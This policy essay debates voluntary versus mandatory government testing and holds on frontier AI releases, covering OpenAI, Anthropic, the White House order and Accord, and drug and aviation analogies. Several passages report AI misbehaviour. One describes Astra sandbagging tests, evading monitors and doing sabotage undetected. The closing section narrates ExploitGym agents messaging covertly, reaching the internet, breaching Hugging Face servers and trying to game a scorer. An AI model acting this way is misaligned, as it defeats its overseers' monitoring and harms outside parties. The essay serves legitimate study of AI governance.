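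Read literally, the framework calls for development of a Critical model to halt until the company has specified safeguards for that rating. OpenAI let work that met the new controls continue. It could reasonably answer that the rating was still provisional, or that the new controls were the required safeguards. But no outsider had the authority to accept or reject either answer, and the company could choose the reading that let some of the work continue.

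The Hugging Face break-in had already stopped other work. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model improves through graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI also described a new monitoring system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. The expense of these measures suggests that the company took the provisional rating seriously.

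On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and announced in the same post that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. In that post, OpenAI also disclosed for the first time what safeguards at this grade must achieve. They must stop malicious users from developing new exploits or attacking hardened targets, and quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself.

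Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions at release. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. It warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security.

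The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's case for release. It reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra's behaviour drew about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But it also reports that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

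OpenAI gave more weight to the improvement in behaviour. It noted that the evasion had appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions overall. That judgement is defensible, but an independent examiner might still have asked for more time, because OpenAI's case for release relied partly on monitoring, and Astra was better than its predecessor at defeating it.

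### Delays that companies chose

Developers have also held models back without a rule requiring it, as Anthropic did with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

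Anthropic paused general releases because of its misuse classifiers, and the pause has delayed some launches, according to the Amodei essay that Johnson quotes. The pause will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers to a standard it sets itself.

The six-week postponement of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, is separate from the pause on general releases. The postponement is mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, Lotz reports. No particular security incident prompted it, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. It delays a model that does not yet exist, while the pause, which has no fixed length, keeps back models that customers could otherwise be using now.

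These delays suggest that developers will not always rush a dangerous model to market. Anthropic accepted a pause in general release only months after weakening its written pledge, and OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month. Anthropic held back its releases because its classifiers were poor, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved unreliably. These reasons differ from the one a High-rating trigger would use, and models with High ratings that did better on those points were released.

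The companies can reverse such choices as freely as they made them. A customer or official who thinks Anthropic has lifted its pause too early can complain, but can't point to a published score that the classifiers failed to reach.

### What binds and what rests on judgement

If a model is rated High, OpenAI's own rules require the company to secure it, put misuse safeguards in place before release, and assess in writing how well they work and what risk remains. For major launches, OpenAI has also promised to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for deploying the model, along with a description of the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. Outsiders can use these publications to check whether OpenAI followed most of the procedure.

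OpenAI controls whether a model is released because it decides what rating the model gets, how much protection is sufficient, whether a rival's conduct justifies less, and whether to change the rules. A High rating therefore commits OpenAI to safety work before a launch, but not to any minimum delay or to accepting anyone else's verdict on that work.

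## The case for leaving release to developers, with voluntary government testing

The Trump administration wants to leave release decisions to developers. Trump told reporters in September that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On this view, government testers should still get early access to the strongest models, but only with the developer's consent and without the power to stop a release.

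### Why developers should decide

The people who trained a model know it best because they have its training data, its earlier versions and the full record of its tests. An outside tester with a few weeks' access might well have missed the leaked answer that OpenAI's staff found in their protein test. Government testers have relied on developers' knowledge before. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* recalled "a lot of hand holding" by companies, which explained what they expected each model to do.

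The same official believed that the government was now ready to test models without that help. In cybersecurity, the government may also know more than a developer about how real attackers work. Gold reported that when Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the centre offered technical, scientific and national security expertise beyond Microsoft's own. Developers' knowledge is therefore a good reason to trust their judgment of how a model behaves, but a weaker reason to trust their judgment of what an attacker could do with it.

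A second argument is that the government has too few testers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that CAISI lacks the technical staff and computing power of the big companies. She wasn't arguing against a hold, but opponents of one can use her point. When testers are scarce, a compulsory test makes every developer wait, while a voluntary one lets the launch go ahead after a less thorough examination. Congress could ease the shortage by raising CAISI's budget, so the argument is stronger against introducing a hold today than against ever having one.

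David Sacks and other White House advisers warned in June that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency ran it, according to Hindustan Times. Even a short wait would be noticeable because leading laboratories release models so often. The median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026). A 30-day wait would take up about three-fifths of the 2026 gap. It need not reduce the number of releases, because a company can work on its next model in the meantime, but customers would get each model a month later.

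Some of those customers use the models to defend against cyberattacks. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 50 partners through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing, and R&D World reports that the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. If the partners had received Mythos a month later, attackers would have had another month to find the same flaws. This is a strong objection to a hold on every kind of release, but a much weaker one to a hold on general release alone, which would have allowed Glasswing to go ahead.

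Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thinks regulation could not keep up. He told a security conference in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was approved, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Technical thresholds do go out of date quickly, as OpenAI found when its models became too capable for its own cyber tests. But a law could let an agency update the thresholds, as the administration's own scheme lets officials revise a classified benchmark.

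Finally, officials could use a veto over software for political ends, and the administration's record gives some grounds for worry. In April, the White House abruptly asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading CAISI, and some officials attributed this to its feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times. Before the White House met AI companies in August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask how it assessed models and why it had imposed export restrictions on Anthropic. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that they wanted clear public rules instead of shifting instructions from the White House. The senators favoured legislation, the opposite of what Sacks wants, but anyone who shares their distrust has a reason to hesitate before letting the same officials block releases, and more staff or faster tests would not remove that reason.

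### The order Trump postponed and the order he signed

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI testing. The draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release, if developers agreed. It assigned classified evaluations to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, and would have helped security testers in finance and healthcare get access too.

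Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He had reportedly taken calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

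He signed a narrower version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. In the same 60 days, the departments must design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early.

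That access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many news reports, including one from the Associated Press in Newsday (2026), described the period as running up to public release, as it did in the May draft. Officials given 30 days would have the model for about 90 days before the public if the developer then kept it in restricted release for two months, but for little more than a month if restricted release lasted a week or less.

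Placing the review there is also awkward for people who worry about defenders. The trusted partners in a programme like Glasswing include banks and software companies, which would also have to wait if a developer waits the full 30 days.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. The order does not require the developer to wait for the results, and it sets no consequence for a bad one. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for releasing AI models. The order therefore gives officials no new way to block a release, though another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

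### What the government tests, and what it keeps secret

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day it reviewed the document with staff from more than a dozen companies, some of whom were still discussing whether they needed to meet again to settle the details, according to 高.

The benchmark and the threshold are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the framework is unclassified but the White House has kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would learn the details. The public knows from the order that the benchmark measures hacking ability and that the NSA's director applies the threshold, but not which tasks the benchmark contains or what score makes a model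 "covered". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the threshold is closer to OpenAI's High or its Critical.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. Developers might train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the questions could reveal which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. These reasons don't apply to the rules for taking part or to what officials do with the results, which the White House could publish without revealing any questions.

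The order does not mention biology, so a model that is dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would presumably stay outside the framework, however high its developer rated its biological risk. One example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in biology but placed below High in cyber.

CAISI's agreements with developers are broader. Those made in May with Google, Microsoft and xAI let the centre assess models' effects on national security and public safety before launch and continue testing and research afterwards. The centre is also one of the government's main ways of dealing with the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. But the White House has moved testing towards the security agencies. Officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements, and a national security memorandum published in June omits the centre from its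 section on AI threats. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The framework also exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework concentrates on the strongest American products, which open models did not yet match. CAISI can test an open-weight model after publication without anyone's permission, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to volunteer one beforehand. But the exemption fits badly with the case for developer control, because a developer that misjudges an open-weight model cannot recall it. The capability gap may not last either. The Straits Times described a wave of Chinese open models that already rivalled leading American ones.

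### The White House Accord

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
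- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees repairs.

The Accord therefore covers biology, but the companies do the monitoring and hire the auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Each auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, it could pass with modest controls that worked as designed. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might eventually close this gap.

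Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step". In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he argued that several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended. The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law at some point. For now it creates no legal duty, though Trump calls it morally binding.

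On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February.

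Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance. On 4 December, the deadline for hiring auditors was still four weeks away, so nobody could yet judge the audits.

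Some people who favour industry involvement want a stronger institution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a large say over safety reviews. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, has suggested an industry-backed body under federal supervision that would verify voluntary safety audits. Either body could apply a common standard, which the Accord's separate auditors do not yet have.

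### If a company declines

A voluntary scheme covers only the companies that join it. If one of them declines a test, its rivals must choose between giving the government a month to test their models and launching as early as the company that declined. Each rival would have a reason to shorten its next test, and the scheme could break down even if no company formally left.

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that no company has yet gained by declining a test. Press accounts of the August framework are consistent with this, since they name participants and report no refusals. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. But a company can take part without submitting every model, and the White House has not published a list of the models tested. If a developer had skipped a test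 or allowed only two days for it, the public would probably not know. The defenders' reply may be true, but because the scheme is secret, people outside it cannot confirm that.

Open-weight developers come closest to a counterexample. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which shook investors' confidence in the American lead, and the August exemption keeps such models out of the review. But the framework was not yet finished when K3 came out, so Moonshot had not declined a test. Customers also choose Chinese open models largely for their low price, so the lack of a voluntary test probably had little to do with K3's success.

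Refusing the government can also hurt a company. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company rejected contract terms that allowed any lawful use of its models, although a federal court later blocked the designation. The dispute concerned military contracts, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. Ji drew a broader conclusion in August, telling 高 that the White House was running a "soft compliance system", in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security. OpenAI's agreement to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request is consistent with her account.

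If Ji is right, companies cooperate with voluntary testing partly because they fear what officials might do to them. That fear makes a refusal less likely, but it weakens the argument about political misuse. Officials can use informal pressure to favour one company over another, just as they could with a veto, and the pressured company has no published standard to cite and no formal order to challenge in court.

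A developer could also cooperate fully and then release the model against the testers' advice. The June order makes no provision for this, so the outcome would depend on the developer's judgement and any pressure from officials. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays this autumn suggest that they would heed a serious warning. A company short of money, with a rival's launch a week away, would have more reason to ignore one, though no such case is publicly known yet.

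## The case for a mandatory hold

Supporters of a mandatory hold object that a voluntary system leaves the decision to the developer, which has the most to gain from an early launch. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei, who runs an AI company, agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Why a company's own caution may fall short

A developer that rates its model High is acknowledging that the model could contribute to severe harm and that its safeguards must work for release to be safe. Until someone else tests those safeguards, the public's only assurance that they work comes from the company that wants to sell the model.

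The developer collects the revenue from a launch, while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Suppose waiting a month would cost a developer $1 billion and lower the chance of a $300 billion attack by one percentage point (the figures are invented). The wait would prevent $3 billion of damage on average. If courts made the developer pay for a tenth of the damage, waiting would save it only $300 million on average, so it would be better off financially launching now.

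Heavier liability would narrow that gap. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with safety regulations, but he doesn't think liability alone is enough. Victims of a cyberattack might struggle to show which model the attacker used, and no company could fully compensate victims in the worst cases.

Competition adds to the problem. Two rivals might both prefer that each test for another month, yet both launch now because neither wants to wait alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Freedom Bunker (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also claimed Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. That is the company's own estimate, and the loss was evidently bearable. Investors bought $81.3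 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, after its October prospectus disclosed a training delay. A company with less money might find the same wait much harder.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. When a responsible practice draws recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down, and he says those firms then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works better for inexpensive practices, such as publishing a risk report, than for giving up a month's sales.

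A binding rule would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because a company's domestic rivals would have to wait too. An agreement among the leading laboratories cannot do this because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, it does not bind other developers. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Some of the disadvantage would remain even under a law, because Congress cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights in China.

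The rule would also give the final decision to an official who does not profit from the launch and answers to Congress and the courts. The developer would still build the model, design its safeguards and keep its weights, but could not release it over the government's objection. Officials have biases too. They may delay a release too readily, because an official who approves a model that later helps an attacker will take the blame, while few people will notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay. An official whose president wants to win a technology race may instead approve a release too readily.

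### Which models would have to wait

A law could require any model that its developer rates High to wait for a government test before release. The developer already does the grading, so the rule would take little extra work to apply, and it would not delay models that nobody suspects of being dangerous. But it would give developers a reason to grade leniently, and only OpenAI uses the label High.

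The main current proposals avoid this problem by requiring tests of every model that meets a legal definition, rather than making the developer's own rating the trigger. Anthropic's legislative framework, published in June, covers models capable of posing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The model must have taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and its developer must earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The think tank Third Way wants a mandatory review of every frontier model released in the United States, with "frontier" defined by the amount of training and by capability. The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced with a Republican colleague in November, would require a review of every "covered" model before release.

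Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, explain why a legal definition might be better. They define frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has them. They suggest using a very large amount of training compute as an initial test for such models, but concede that their definition is not precise enough for a regulator to use.

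A rating trigger and a legal definition would now cover many of the same models at OpenAI, because nearly every new flagship rates High. They would differ most for a company that grades its own models leniently, whose models would escape a rating trigger but still meet a legal definition. But a definition based on computing power can miss a dangerous model that was trained with little of it.

Critics of such rules suspect that large companies would write them to keep rivals out. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". Anthropic's size thresholds partly address this concern, because a start-up below them would face no test. But it would face one once it grew large enough to challenge the leaders, and the thresholds would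 also exempt a small company whose model was dangerous.

A better answer is to limit the incumbents' influence over the regulator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes cooling-off periods, which would make officials wait before moving between the regulator and the industry. It also proposes panels that represent several interests, and enough in-house technical staff that the regulator does not have to rely on companies' expertise. These measures would reduce the danger but not remove it, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on the strongest models.

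Incumbents could also write rules that are too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). A review that missed a danger could do more harm than no review, because customers and officials would trust the result.

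### Amodei's five principles

Amodei made his first detailed proposal in June. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). On 30 November he extended the proposal to training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of his five principles, which would apply to companies developing models at or near the frontier:

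1. Risk assessments. Developers must assess a model's risks before general release, and also when they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They must publicly disclose serious incidents that their models cause.
2. Testing and auditing. A government agency or a government-licensed third party must test and audit the models. If a model poses a risk that society cannot accept, the authorities can block its release, or its training and use inside the company, under a clear procedure.
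3. Embedded evaluators. Developers must give independent evaluators access close to that of employees, so that they can check what the safety measures are and how well staff carry them out.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. After training a frontier model that is much more capable than earlier ones, a developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
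5. Safety standards that rise with capability. If a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting the matching standards for safety and security, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

He wants these rules to be a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

Only the second and fifth principles give the government power to stop a release. The second depends on what a tester finds. The fifth is closer to a High trigger because it starts from a capability threshold, but a model with adequate safeguards could still be released. Amodei therefore doesn't propose that a High rating should trigger an automatic hold.

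The principles need working rules before anyone can apply them. thezvi supports the required risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify them tightly enough to stop companies from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with Californian law and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. He also says AI companies have not kept their promise to give embedded evaluators full access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

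Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome, though his critics disagree about what it is. Some accuse him of wanting the law to slow his rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that one of them suggested Anthropic had missed its training schedule and wanted competitors to wait for it. But a wait of equal length for everyone would not by itself let a lagging company overtake the leader, because the leader would finish waiting first. It would help the lagging company mainly if the leader's advantage came from using new models to build the next ones, which the fourth principle restricts.

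Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but makes nearly the opposite charge, arguing that Anthropic's lobbying shows it wants little oversight. Common Dreams reports that he claims Anthropic has promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says he will make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

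Bullock's evidence is a good reason to be wary of Anthropic's legislative drafting, especially on thresholds and the grounds for a hold. It does not refute the argument about incentives, which others made before Amodei's proposal. Anderljung and colleagues concluded in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to provide enough protection, though their group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If a company's commercial interests can distort its lobbying on safety, they can presumably also distort its launch decisions.

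### Who would test, and who would decide

Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing itself. According to MeriTalk, he argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A tester without a clearance can see that a model has found a way into a water company's control system, but may not know whether a hostile state is already looking for the same flaw. An agency such as the NSA might know, and could treat the result as urgent.

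The argument about clearances is convincing for the classified part of a test. It is a weaker reason to exclude private testers, since the government can clear their staff, as it does for defence contractors. The argument about capacity applies to some government bodies too, including CAISI. Secret reviews would make it harder for the public to judge the officials who conduct them.

The proposals divide the powers as follows.

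| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essay, June | Public bodies, or private ones that the government approves and inspects | The government |
| Amodei's principles, November | A government agency or a licensed third party | The authorities, under a clear procedure |
| American AI Security Act, November | The NSA | The government; release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

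Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed its review deadline, so officials could not block a release by doing nothing.

Le Pogam also objects that nobody would check the regulator. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. This is a fair criticism of the November essay's emphasis, but Amodei had asked in June for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the government intervened against Claude Fable 5 that month, Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

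A statute could include those guarantees. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests oversight boards, limits on what officials may use their powers for, and sunset clauses, under which the powers lapse unless lawmakers renew them. Companies could also challenge an order in court, though a 30-day hold might end before a judge ruled. For short holds, requiring officials to publish their reasons would probably restrain them more than a right of appeal would.

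The current arrangement offers few such protections. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system. Third Way warns that unpredictable, politicised decisions could even let more dangerous models reach the market. Anyone who distrusts officials therefore has some reason to prefer a published law to private pressure, provided the law limits what officials can demand.

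### What drugs and aircraft can teach

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. Regulators of new drugs and aircraft designs use approval regulation, which requires the maker to show that a product meets the required standard before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering the same approach for frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for deployment and possibly for development.

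The comparison with aircraft works best for hidden dangers. Just as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software, a model's customers cannot easily tell whether it could help someone make a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities can spread quickly. These problems make it risky to wait for evidence of harm before acting.

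A general-purpose model is harder to test than a drug, which has a stated use and dose and effects that its maker can measure in volunteers. The model has no fixed list of uses, and nobody can run a trial in which participants try to start an epidemic. *Certified Safe* notes that the Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals show that a regulator can review AI software with a defined medical purpose, but they offer little guidance on how to test a model that anyone can ask for anything.

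Unlike drug testers, AI testers also have to anticipate deliberate attackers, because people search for new jailbreaks from the day a model appears. New tools can also make a released model more capable. One approval before launch would therefore not be enough, and Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information emerges and to update their safeguards.

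Drug trials commonly last years, and a regulator that took as long to approve an AI model would still be reviewing it long after its successors were ready. But nobody can recall an open-weight model the way aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft, so the case for checking before release is stronger for these models than for aircraft.

*Certified Safe* recommends three urgent preparatory steps and four more that governments should pursue before they apply approval regulation to frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues warn against both overregulating and moving too slowly. They want assessments to allow for release with safeguards, so that the regulator has options between approval and a ban.

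Aviation also shows how a mandatory system can fail. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) blames the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 on a regulatory failure. The Federal Aviation Administration had long relied on engineers who were paid by manufacturers but reported directly to the agency. Under a later system, units within the manufacturers chose the staff who did this work, and the manufacturers managed those staff. Press reports after the crashes indicated that managers had discouraged several Boeing employees from reporting safety problems they had found in the aircraft's software.

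The regulator was also weak. A 2012 investigation substantiated complaints that the agency's managers had ignored or overridden their own staff's efforts to hold Boeing accountable. So a licence alone would not make an AI tester independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies. A law that relied on such testers would have to settle who chooses them, who pays them and who can dismiss them. If the developer controls all three, a mandatory hold could still leave much of the release decision to the developer.

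## The case for a different trigger or an earlier one

Some people want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model but think a High rating at release is the wrong trigger. One objection is that the rating ignores safeguards. Another is that a model may have done damage long before anyone proposes to release it.

### Judging the risk that safeguards leave

Suppose one model has a High rating, but its safeguards stop 999 out of every 1,000 people who try to misuse it (the figures are invented). Another model falls just short of High and has no safeguards. Releasing the less capable model may well be more dangerous, yet a hold triggered by the rating would stop only the more capable one.

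Amodei's June proposal avoids this result because a block would depend on a finding of unacceptable risk "in light of third-party assessment" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei urges stronger AI regulations to address serious threats*). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic eventually wants to choose models for testing by their capability instead of the computing used to train them, because developers will probably need less computing to build a dangerous model. A rating like High might then determine which models need a test, but a hold would still depend on the test results.

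Basing the hold on the risk that remains after safeguards also gives developers a stronger incentive to improve those safeguards, because doing so can shorten the wait. If every High-rated model waits 30 days, a company that spends heavily on classifiers waits as long as one that spends nothing.

Safeguards can greatly change a model's behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their assigned task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and they measured a model's own misbehaviour, not a hostile user's chance of getting help. They still suggest that a test without safeguards is a poor guide to how the finished product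 will behave.

Safeguards are harder to test than capabilities. A tester can prove that a model is able to build a working attack by getting it to build one, but failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that nobody else will, and many more people will be looking after release. The dispute in June between American officials and Anthropic over Claude Fable 5 centred on a jailbreak.

An official could respond to a later failure by ordering the developer to take a hosted model offline, as Amodei's June proposal would allow. But that power is useless once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the developer cannot restore any safeguards they remove. A sensible tester would therefore assess an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards. The remaining risk would then depend almost entirely on capability, so a hold based on remaining risk would stop mostly the same models as a hold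 based on the rating.

The argument is much stronger for hosted models, provided the test also covers how well the company protects the weights from theft. But testing the safeguards takes time, so the model must either be held back until the result is known or released before then.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People who think release is too late for a first check can point to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full abilities. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some were impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

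OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. On 8 July, some began leaving one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

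Agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the same service. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined these with weaknesses in the company's systems. Within 13 hours of first running their own code on Hugging Face's systems, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

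METR concluded that the agents' attack was mainly an attempt to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They knew that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who investigated the incident with two METR employees, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. OpenAI first publicly described the research model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but OpenAI's August report describes it as a prototype that the company never intended to release. A release rule would eventually have applied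 to a model meant for customers, but it might never have applied to this one.

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. They shut it down, fixed the flaws they had found and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face started four days later, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

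This timeline comes from OpenAI, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or response. The three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they said the agents were often unreliable. The investigators' counts are therefore approximate, but the two reports agree on the main events.

### Other companies' accidents

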